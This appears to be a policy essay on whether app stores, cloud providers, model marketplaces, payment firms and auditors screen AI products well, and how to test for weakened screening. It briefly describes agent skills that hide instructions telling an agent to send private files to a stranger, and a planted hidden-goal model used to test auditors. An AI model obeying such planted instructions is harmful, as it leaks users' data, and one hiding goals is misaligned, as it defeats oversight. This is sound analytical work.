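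Refusals based on a provider's own screening are harder to find. Providers routinely check their records for fraud and security threats, but they publish few details about the accounts they close. There seems to be no public case of a provider refusing a major AI developer because the provider's own checks suggested that a model was too dangerous. This is not very surprising, since providers can't normally inspect the models.

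### Refusals required by law

Until recently, American law did little to make providers refuse customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

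In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of all their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help hackers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have adopted it since. The department could probably still revive the identity checks, because the proposal's text on Justia (2024) bases them on the 2021 order.

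A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs, and it applies to the combined total when an operator links several data centres.

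Data centres that already provided this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that they will have to identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for indirect ownership.

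This gives a provider a much stronger reason to refuse than bad publicity does. A data centre that can't buy American chips may have no business left, so *L* is large. The rule also applies to the chips in every country, so a refused customer can't switch to a foreign rival that uses them, which lowers *s*. But the rule restricts customers by where they come from, so an American developer whose model fails every safety test can still rent as many chips as it can pay for.

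Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider would still have to decide whether to report a paying customer. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them.

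### Privacy, cost and moving abroad

Some critics think customer checks conflict with privacy law. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites one such objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Heim and colleagues reply that their checks would cover only a few companies with enormous workloads, and that European privacy law mostly protects information about individuals. This is a good answer for checks on who is training a frontier model, but a weaker one for automated monitoring of what millions of people do with a finished model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* expresses doubt that providers could do such monitoring legally or profitably on the necessary scale.

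Foreign customers may also worry about what a provider would tell its government. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 American authorities used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European developer with nothing to hide might still prefer a provider that the United States could not order to do this.

The cost of checks depends mostly on how many customers they cover. The 2024 proposal applied to every foreign customer, however small, and a US government advisory committee argued that it would hurt providers' competitiveness without doing much to stop hackers. A check that covers only the largest customers is much easier to justify, because even a $100,000 investigation would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $100 million contract.

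The risk that customers will move abroad is more serious. Heim and colleagues expect that rules in one country alone would push the riskiest projects towards places with less oversight, and some governments might keep their rules weak to attract data centres. They suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, or a "club" of countries that get American chips only if they supervise their providers. A common legal minimum would also protect careful providers from losing clients to lax ones. It would work only while customers couldn't get equally good chips outside the club.

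Some people don't need a large cloud provider. *Beyond Training* describes an argument that efficient models with downloadable weights have made controls on cloud computing partly obsolete, because anyone with suitable machines can run the models. Cloud providers still have a lot of power over a company that needs 40,000 linked chips for three months, since few companies can supply them.

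## App stores, model marketplaces and payment firms

Someone who runs an AI app or model on their own device still has to get it from somewhere, and often has to pay for it. Outside China, most phone apps come from Apple's App Store or Google Play. Many websites offer downloadable AI models, and most of them let anyone upload for free. If competition for clients were the main cause of weak screening, the two app stores should screen much better than the model sites.

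A developer that Apple turns down can't reach the same customers through Google, because Google Play doesn't run on iPhones. *s* is therefore low in the refusal formula, except for developers that can manage with a website. Android phones can install apps from outside Google Play, but most people don't bother.

### How the stores check apps

A developer submits its app with a description and answers questions that determine the age rating. The store then runs automated checks, and at Apple a person usually tries the app as well. Apple said it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million. It told a court in 2021 that it had about 500 reviewers. If it still has roughly that many, each reviewer handles about 60 submissions a day, or eight minutes each.

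Stores also review updates, but an app can load material from the developer's server, and the developer can change that material at any time. If the store finds a problem later, it can remove the app, which stops new downloads but usually leaves the app working on phones that already have it.

Both stores take a commission of up to 30% on subscriptions and other digital purchases, though many small developers pay 15%.

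### Apps that undress people

A "nudify" app uses AI to make a fake nude image of a real person from an ordinary photo. Google Play bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", and Apple bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material". In 2026, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, tested three times how well the stores enforce these rules. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

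TTP searched the stores, downloaded the apps that came up, and tested them with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It asked image and video apps to undress the women, and "face swap" apps to put their faces on nude bodies.

| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list of apps from CNBC | Top 10 results for each of 7 terms | First 15 results for each of 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old boy |
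| Apps that failed | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google (38 in both) | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | 135 across the two stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removals | 28 at Apple, 31 at Google | 15 at Apple, 7 at Google | Both stores removed some |

The three columns don't show a trend, because the searches differed. The download and revenue figures, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover all uses of these apps. Some are popular photo and video editors, and most of their customers have presumably never tried to undress anyone. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the October total includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

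Even so, the apps were easy to find. In April, about 40% of the apps that came up in TTP's searches could undress a woman or put her in skimpy clothing. Apple had sold the top position in three of the searches to such apps, and its autocomplete led TTP to nine more. Of all the apps TTP found, 31 were rated suitable for minors. By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but searching for harmless terms such as "AI photo editor" from the teenage accounts still turned up plenty of such apps.

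Blocking search terms can't do much about apps that never advertise the feature. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps by searching for "face swap" and tested the 155 that let a user combine any two pictures. About 70% put a clothed person's face on a nude body without restriction. None of the apps described itself as a nudify app. The failure rate was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's, even though Apple has long defended its control of the iPhone by arguing that its review keeps people safe.

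Some developers deceive the reviewers. In November, Wired reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet photo editors. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that each app contacted a server that determined whether to show the harmless version or a hidden deepfake generator. Arriving from a sexually explicit advertisement on Meta's platforms was one thing that seemed to unlock the generator. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

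Apple's explanation is partly fair, because an eight-minute review can't detect a feature that a server will switch on later. But it doesn't account for the apps that undressed TTP's test pictures on request, and a store could catch many of the apps that hide this feature by clicking on the advertisements, as their customers did. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes a letter in which three senators asked Apple and Google about these apps, including how the companies monitor apps after approval and identify repeat offenders.

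### Grok stays in the stores

The most prominent case involved a much larger client. Around the end of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photos other people had posted to undress the women in them. A coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children.

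In January 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and two colleagues asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until the problem was fixed. By then X had restricted the feature for people who didn't pay, but subscribers and anyone with the Grok app could still use it, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). X later promised to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Both apps stayed in both stores throughout. When TTP tested Grok again for its April report, Grok refused to undress the women in the pictures.

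Apple and Google may have pressed X in private, so leaving the apps up doesn't prove that they did nothing. But they have removed other apps much faster. The senators pointed to apps for reporting sightings of immigration officers, which the stores took down in October 2025 under government pressure. In 2018 Apple removed the social network Tumblr after child abuse images appeared on it, and Tumblr banned adult content within weeks.

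Removing X would have harmed Apple more than removing a face-swap app. X has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have blamed Apple. Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued Apple in August 2025, claiming that the App Store favoured ChatGPT over Grok, and a removal would have given xAI's lawyers another example. X is one of the few app makers that could seriously harm a store for refusing its app, even though it had no other store through which to reach iPhone users.

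### Is the commission to blame?

TTP suggests that Apple and Google have been less than vigilant because they earn money from these apps. Low liability is another possible explanation, and it would call for a different remedy.

The commission on the smaller apps is tiny for these companies. If the apps in the January investigation had paid the full 30% on all $117 million, Apple and Google together would have earned about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Apple's services business alone brought in about $109 billion in its 2025 financial year. For the apps in the October investigation, which took in $3.9 billion, the same calculation gives almost $1.2 billion. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly treats the full $3.9 billion as the two companies' revenue.

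A store doesn't have to give up even that share. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all undressed women in TTP's January tests. By April they refused to produce nudity, though they would still show a woman in a bikini. They remained in the stores and were presumably still paying commission. This matches the refusal formula's assumption about how a client without alternatives will behave.

The stores' behaviour doesn't look much like an attempt to protect income either. They removed dozens of apps soon after journalists sent them a list, whereas a company that cared about the commission would probably have argued. But they had failed to find the apps on their own.

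The refusal formula can't explain this on its own, because it applies only to a gatekeeper that already knows about a fault. A store first has to decide whether to look for faults. If it carried 5,000 AI image apps and spent $20 a month testing each one, testing would cost $1.2 million a year, which Apple and Google could easily afford. So neither the commission nor the cost of testing seems large enough to explain the failure, unless the stores expected to lose almost nothing by not looking.

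They had some reason to expect that. Daffalla and colleagues found few legal routes in the United States for restricting this kind of software. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process for victims (IBTimes UK, *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*). But the Act targets the images and barely addresses stores that distribute the tools. When Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images in November 2026, they sued Grok's owner, SpaceX.

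The stores also have little reputation at stake. An iPhone owner disgusted by Apple's record can realistically switch only to Android, where the record is about as bad. The people in the pictures may not be customers. A market with only two sellers therefore keeps both *s* and *R* low, much as the audit market does for the four largest firms.

If this explanation is right, the stores should act when someone makes it riskier for them to do nothing, and they have. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent them cease-and-desist letters over eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting*, 2026). Within days, Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reported that Apple had removed several of them. In October, three days after TTP asked for comment on its third report, Apple explicitly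 banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule on hidden features.

The evidence is somewhat one-sided because apps that Apple rejects rarely make the news. Apple turns down well over a million submissions a year, and some of them must have been nudify apps. The commission could also affect review indirectly. A store that earns money from every app has a reason to keep its review fast and undemanding for all developers, even if it would be willing to lose any one of them.

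### Model marketplaces

Most model marketplaces take no commission on downloads. Hugging Face, the largest, hosts more than 2 million models of every kind and makes money from business customers. Civitai specialises in image models and sells credits and memberships to people who generate pictures on its site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have their own catalogues, where business customers can pick a model and run it on that provider's cloud.

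| | What it forbids | How it checks | Where a refused model can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Harmful sexual content, including sexual images of people who haven't consented, and malware | Scans files for malware, but relies heavily on user reports for the rest | Another website or a file-sharing network |
| Civitai | Sexual images of real people, and since May 2025 any model of a real person | Filters, tags, moderators and user reports | Hugging Face and archive sites |
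| Amazon, Google and Microsoft catalogues | Illegal and abusive uses by customers | Choose which models to feature, test some of them, and monitor use automatically | Rented machines, often from the same company |

The best evidence on how these rules work in practice is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study that looked for models adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person. The researchers collected every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", then searched descriptions and tags for words such as "porn" that suggested a sexual purpose. In a second part of the study, they labelled 15,349 popular image models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand.

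Researchers found almost 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. They examined 2,000 of the models more closely and found that 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Most of the models were LoRAs, small files that adjust a general image model without retraining all of it. Making one takes as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer.

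Civitai already banned sexual images of real people at the time. But a model trained on a woman's face can produce an ordinary portrait or a pornographic one, and Civitai can't see what someone makes with it after downloading it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, so their evidence of sexual intent comes from what uploaders wrote. That evidence probably misses uploaders who were careful about their wording.

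If one site refuses a model, the uploader can post it on another for free, so *s* is close to 1. But *F* is close to zero, because uploaders don't pay the site either. As with the app stores, refusing a known deepfake model costs a marketplace very little, but the marketplace has little reason to look for such models. If deepfakes attract many of the paying users on a site like Civitai, a strict rule could also send those users to a rival along with the models.

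The large cloud catalogues compete more directly for well-known models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it by the end of the month. Microsoft said the model had first undergone extensive safety testing. At about the same time, researchers at Cisco sent 50 harmful requests to R1 and reported that it complied with every one. Microsoft supplied the model with a content filter, so its customers may not have got the same behaviour. Still, a catalogue that spent three months on testing would have lost customers to one that spent ten days, and any customer could have downloaded R1 and run it on rented machines.

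### Add-ons for AI agents

Stores for AI agents are newer still. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on a person's computer and can use their files, e-mail and accounts. Users can add "skills", which are packages of instructions and code, from a public store called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills in the store and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious. Nearly all of these seemed to belong to a single campaign, which told users to install an extra program that stole their passwords. At the time, anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could publish a skill.

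ClawHub charged no commission, so it had no sales revenue to gain from letting these skills in. It had grown very fast and had hardly any screening to weaken. It quickly added a way to report skills and, within days, automatic scans by the malware service VirusTotal. Malicious skills harm the store's own users, who can complain and leave, whereas a woman whose face appears in a Civitai model has no such influence over Civitai.

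Scans catch known malware more easily than they catch a skill whose plain-English instructions trick the agent into sending private files to a stranger. Reviewers of agent add-ons therefore face the same difficulty as reviewers of face-swap apps, since the harmful behaviour may not appear until someone uses the product in a particular way.

### When a supplier further up steps in

Every store and marketplace depends on other companies, and pressure from one of them can work where years of complaints have failed. For example, one app in TTP's April report, Uncensored AI, used xAI's image generator to undress a woman, even though Grok's own app refused to. The developer said it had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content, and it tightened the settings. An image-model company that enforced one rule on all its business customers could fix many apps at once, without any store having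 to find them.

Payment firms can have an even broader effect. Visa and Mastercard usually deal with a website through a bank or a processor such as Stripe, which signs the website up and answers to the card networks for what the site sells. The networks can fine the bank if a merchant breaks their rules. Mastercard also runs a list of merchants that banks have dropped for serious violations. Other banks check the list before taking a new client, and a merchant normally stays on it for five years. The list lowers *s* far more than anything app stores or model marketplaces have.

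Payment companies have influenced what the model marketplace Civitai allows. Journalists had been writing about deepfake models on the site since 2023. In April 2025, Civitai banned several extreme kinds of sexual content, hoping to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor still left in May because it did not want to support a site with AI-generated explicit material. Civitai then banned all models of real people, including harmless ones. 404 Media reported that Civitai told users it needed to do this to continue talks with new payment companies.

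The timing of the ban and Civitai's own account of it suggest that the payment companies were a major cause. New laws may also have contributed, since Civitai cited them too and President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that same month.

Some of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face, where 404 Media found in July 2025 that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though others may have ended up on file-sharing networks or in private groups. Nobody can take back the millions of copies people had already downloaded. The ban still made the models harder for casual users to find, which probably matters because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with no particular skill.

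Payment firms have less influence over apps in the large stores. When someone buys a subscription inside an iPhone app, Apple takes the payment, so the purchase appears to the card network as one from Apple, not the app. To stop that payment, Visa would have to threaten Apple, a far more valuable client than Civitai. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies about deepfake abuse, according to Sherman. In a letter on EPIC's site, a coalition complains that leading firms in both industries ignored the attorneys general.

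### The dispute over Steam and itch.io

Many people who dislike deepfakes also dislike giving card companies this much power. Their main example is a dispute in July 2025 over two computer game stores. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games featuring rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, removed hundreds of adult titles and added a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors and banks. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid all its adult games (more than 20,000 items) from search while it worked out which the processors would accept.

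Those games included many that nobody had complained about. Developers objected that itch.io had hidden serious work about sexuality and abuse, as well as games with gay and transgender characters. About a week later, itch.io restored its free adult games to search because they involved no payment, but not the paid ones. A small store can't risk arguing with its processor over individual games, so it blocks whole categories.

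It was also unclear who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly, and that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the company's brand. That rule leaves the judgement to Mastercard alone. Developers who lost sales therefore couldn't find anyone who accepted responsibility or anywhere to appeal.

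The critics have a strong case when the content is legal and the card network judges it by the effect on its own image. Their case is weaker when the content is illegal or the victim is easy to identify, as with a sexual deepfake. But the same rule and the same chain of banks handle both kinds of content, and the card companies have little reason to distinguish carefully between them. They lose almost nothing by dropping a small website, so they are likely to be too strict with small websites and too lenient with their largest clients.

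### Laws that open the app stores

Competition authorities have spent years trying to reduce Apple's and Google's control over apps. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone owners in the EU install apps from rival stores. (The Act calls such large platforms "gatekeepers", in a different sense from the one used here.) Apple still checks apps from rival stores for malware and fraud, but it doesn't apply its content rules to them.

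The difference became obvious in February 2025, when a rival store called AltStore PAL began offering Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornography. Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risk to children and did not approve of the app, but had to allow it under EU law. Hot Tub is legal and is not a nudify app, but a developer of nudify apps could try the same route. A refusal by Apple therefore achieves less in Europe than in the United States. The Act lets Apple take measures that are strictly necessary to protect the phone's security, but fake nude images do not threaten that security.

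In April 2025, a US federal judge in *Epic v. Apple* ordered Apple to let apps send customers to outside websites to pay, and barred it from charging commission on those purchases. An appeals court later upheld the finding that Apple had defied an earlier order, but reopened the question of what it could charge. Apps still have to pass Apple's review. The ruling reduces Apple's income from a nudify app that uses an outside payment page, which would help if the commission were the main problem. The app's developer also needs its own payment processor, so the card companies' rules apply again.

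In a letter about Grok, Senator Ron Wyden and two other senators told Apple and Google that taking no action against X would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators thus used the companies' defence in competition cases as a reason for stricter screening. If Apple can't show that its review protects people, judges and regulators have less reason to preserve it.

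A rival store could also be stricter than Apple, for example by accepting image apps only if they have passed an independent test. Parents might choose such a store for their children. But most customers of a nudify app want a lenient store, and the app's victims don't get to choose. Agreeing on a common standard would remove the advantage of being lenient, though competitors that jointly refuse clients risk breaking antitrust law.

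The EU's AI Act has instead prohibited AI nudification apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The Act's fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies whichever store carries the app, so a developer can't avoid it by moving from Apple's App Store to AltStore PAL.

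The ban is aimed mainly at the companies that supply and use these systems, many of which are small, anonymous or outside Europe. It will probably affect app stores through another EU law, the Digital Services Act, under which a company that knows it is hosting something illegal can become liable if it doesn't remove it quickly. A complaint in Europe that a nudify app is illegal should therefore carry more weight than one that cites only Apple's guidelines. Regulators will still have to decide how to treat the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, whose makers never advertised nudity but didn't prevent it.

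## How to test whether screening has weakened

To detect a change in screening, a regulator, buyer or researcher has to measure the same thing in the same way at least twice. The first measurement should come before new competitors arrive, because it is hard to reconstruct later. The Tech Transparency Project searched the app stores three times but did not repeat the same measurement.

A test can follow four steps:

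1. Decide what counts as a false clearance before looking at any results.
2. Collect routine figures on applications, refusals and departing clients.
3. Look for patterns that weaker screening would produce, and list what else could produce them.
4. Check some decisions again, and submit faulty products to see whether the gatekeeper catches them.

The fourth step gives by far the best evidence. The others are cheaper and mainly help the tester decide where to look.

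### Defining a false clearance

American hospitals show how much the definition matters. Most hospitals in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, qualify through a private accreditor that they choose and pay. Until March 2020, state inspectors repeated a sample of the accreditors' inspections within 60 days, without knowing what the accreditor had found. A serious deficiency counted as "missed" if the state inspectors found it and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable.

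CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, published the results in its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). In the 2019 financial year, inspectors rechecked 99 hospitals and found serious deficiencies at 48. Accreditors had missed at least one deficiency at 42 of these. The official miss rate is 42% because it is a share of all 99 hospitals, but the rate is 88% among the 48 with serious deficiencies.

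Accreditors missed serious deficiencies at seven of 84 home health agencies, an official rate of only 8%. But inspectors had found serious deficiencies at just eight of the agencies, so accreditors missed at least one at 88% of those too. The official rate was a fifth of the rate for hospitals because the agencies had fewer serious deficiencies to find, not because accreditors were better at checking them.

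Accreditors also get no credit in the miss rate for finding only some of a hospital's problems. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, had a miss rate of 100% at the five psychiatric hospitals that inspectors rechecked between October 2019 and early March 2020, although it had recorded some of the problems the inspectors found at all five.

Each of these rules is defensible, but a tester who chooses among them after seeing the results can make a gatekeeper look good or bad. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks in advance, and anyone checking the auditors should do the same. For AI, the tester also needs a saved copy of the version the gatekeeper approved, because otherwise a developer can say that the fault appeared in a later update.

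Judgment calls also need a baseline rate of disagreement. Suppose two auditors with no ties to a developer read the same evidence and reach different conclusions 30% of the time. If a back-check disagrees with the developer's own auditor equally often, that isn't a sign of catering unless the developer's auditor reached the conclusion more favourable to the developer in most of those cases.

### Routine figures

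The tester should ask how many clients applied, how many the gatekeeper refused or approved with conditions, how many left after an adverse finding, and how much of the gatekeeper's income comes from its largest client.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9.1 million submissions and 2.1 million rejections, a rejection rate of 23.0%. The rate was 24.9% the year before, according to figures in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Screening may have weakened slightly, or developers may have fixed more faults before submitting. Most rejections have little to do with harm. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover things like crashes and unfinished apps, about 1.35 million times and its safety rules about 151,000 times. If safety rejections fell by half, the overall rejection rate would drop by less than one percentage point.

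Comparing refusal rates can also be misleading when gatekeepers have different clients. In 2021 the accreditor DNV issued 13 denials in 167 hospital inspections (8%), while the Joint Commission issued four in 913 (0.4%). But an accreditor has to refuse any hospital with a serious deficiency at its first inspection, and first inspections made up a quarter of DNV's inspections and 4% of the Joint Commission's. If all the denials came from first inspections, the denial rates for those inspections would be 31% for DNV and 11% for the Joint Commission. CMS found that accreditors sometimes recorded serious deficiencies as minor ones, which kept the number of denials artificially low.

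In the same year, 904 healthcare facilities of all kinds withdrew from their accreditors, three times as many as were denied accreditation. Some may have expected a bad result, while others closed or wanted a cheaper accreditor. The tester should therefore check what the gatekeeper last found about each client that left. If four in ten clients leave after an adverse finding but only one in twenty after a clean one, price is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving.

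*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its fees from each client, which is above both thresholds. A large share gives the auditor a motive to cater to the client, but doesn't show that it has done so.

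### Warning signs and their rival explanations

| Pattern | How weaker screening could cause it | What else could cause it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few refusals | The gatekeeper overlooks faults | Clients fix faults before applying, or weak clients don't apply | Back-check some approvals |
| Results cluster just inside a limit | The auditor invents results or repeats a test until the product passes | Developers do just enough to comply | Measure again and see whether the cluster remains |
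| Approvals rise but incidents don't fall | The new approvals include worse products | More people use the products, or victims report more | Compare incidents per user for products approved before and after the rise |
| Clients move to one gatekeeper | It is more lenient | It is cheaper, faster or better known | Check whether the clients that moved had adverse findings |
| Reports look alike | The auditor copies reports instead of testing | Similar clients and a standard template | Compare test results and sample sizes, not just wording |

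Clustering exposed the pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it takes a lot of results to see. Six frontier audits can't form a convincing cluster.

The last pattern is at issue in a recent dispute over data security audits. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that former customers of Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for these audits, alleged that 493 of 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies fabricating evidence. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports Delve's reply that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that it supplied only standard templates. Templates could easily explain identical wording, but they would be a poor explanation for identical test results.

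A reviewer who reads only one report may not notice that it was copied. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) now advises reviewers to compare several SOC 2 audits from each firm, often about five, and to check whether the auditors could plausibly have done the work in the time they took (Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*).

A low number of complaints may only mean that complaints don't reach the people responsible for them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when New York State's comptroller examined how New York City enforced its law on hiring software, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. A tester who plans to count complaints should first submit a few to check that they arrive.

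A tester can learn more from incidents by comparing them across the gatekeeper's decisions, much as Becker and Milbourn checked whether credit ratings still predicted default. If products approved without conditions used to cause fewer incidents than products approved with them, and no longer do, the gatekeeper has probably become worse at telling safer products from riskier ones. The difference could also have disappeared because the conditions made the riskier products safer.

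### Active tests

A back-check works best if the second auditor has the same access as the first and doesn't know the first auditor's result. A second auditor with less access may miss the same faults as the first and so appear to confirm that the first did a good job. The first auditor also shouldn't know in advance which cases the second will recheck.

Medicare is giving up part of this check. Under a rule that CMS (2026) published in June, observers will accompany the accreditor's inspectors instead of repeating their inspections. The American Hospital Association says the change will reduce the burden on hospitals. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains that there will be one observer for each inspector.

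Observing a single inspection rules out the possibility that the hospital changed between two inspections. But it tests whether inspectors can do the job while someone watches them, and an inspector who usually caters to hospitals can behave well that day. Observers could also easily miss some of the problems that led to the rule, such as accreditors giving hospitals advance notice of inspections.

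A tester can also apply for approval with a faulty or fictitious product. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did this for *Energy Star Program*, its investigation of the government's label for energy-efficient products. It set up four fake manufacturers and submitted 20 products that didn't exist, including a gas-powered alarm clock. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reported that 15 won approval, two were rejected and three got no answer. Competition can't have caused these approvals, because the government ran the programme itself. Products have needed third-party certification since January 2011, according to GAO.

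To find out whether competition matters, the tester could send the same faulty voice agent to many certifiers and mention in a random half of the applications that a rival has offered faster approval. If those applications succeed more often, the certifiers are probably responding to the threat of losing a client. The test would take dozens of applications, and it couldn't show how certifiers treat frontier developers, because nobody can convincingly pretend to be one.

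For frontier models, a developer or regulator can plant a fault instead. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. All four knew there was something to find, so auditors would probably do worse in an ordinary audit.

An auditor that misses a planted fault may just lack skill or access. If its working notes mention the fault but its report doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that it is catering to its client. Griffin and Tang's study of CDO ratings similarly compared the results of a rating agency's own model with the ratings the agency published.

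Repeat searches of a store should use the same terms, type of account, country and number of results. The tester should also add some new terms, since the store can block the old ones without removing any apps. The sample needs to be fairly large. If 40% of 50 apps fail in one search and 30% of 50 fail in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How many back-checks are enough

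DNV advertised that it had the lowest miss rate of the hospital accreditors in 2018. Two years later its rate was 67%, compared with 38% for the Joint Commission. But inspectors had rechecked only nine DNV hospitals, and six misses out of nine are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

Back-checks would also be slow to reveal false clearances in frontier AI, because there are few audits to recheck. If 20% of clearances are false and a back-check always recognises a false one, the chance that *n* back-checks find none is 0.8^*n*. That chance is still 26% after six back-checks and falls below 5% only after 14. With six developers audited once a year, 14 back-checks would take more than two years even if the regulator rechecked every audit.

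| Share of clearances that are false | Back-checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Years at six a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 14 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 29 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 59 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |

If back-checks catch only half of false clearances, detecting a true false-clearance rate of 20% takes 29 back-checks instead of 14. If the regulator back-checks only one audit in five, as in Gujarat, completing 14 back-checks takes almost 12 years.

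Finding one false clearance also doesn't show that false clearances have become more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their rate from 10% to 30%, the tester would need about 60 back-checks before the change and 60 after. With six developers, it would take 20 years of audits to collect that many.

### Checking claims within an audit

A single audit contains many claims that can be checked separately, such as that only 40 employees can copy a model, or that the model refused 98% of requests for help with a weapon. Suppose 5% of such claims are false, and the tester checks ten from each of six audits. If the errors were independent, the chance of finding no false ones among the 60 claims would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so one year of audits would be enough to detect the problem.

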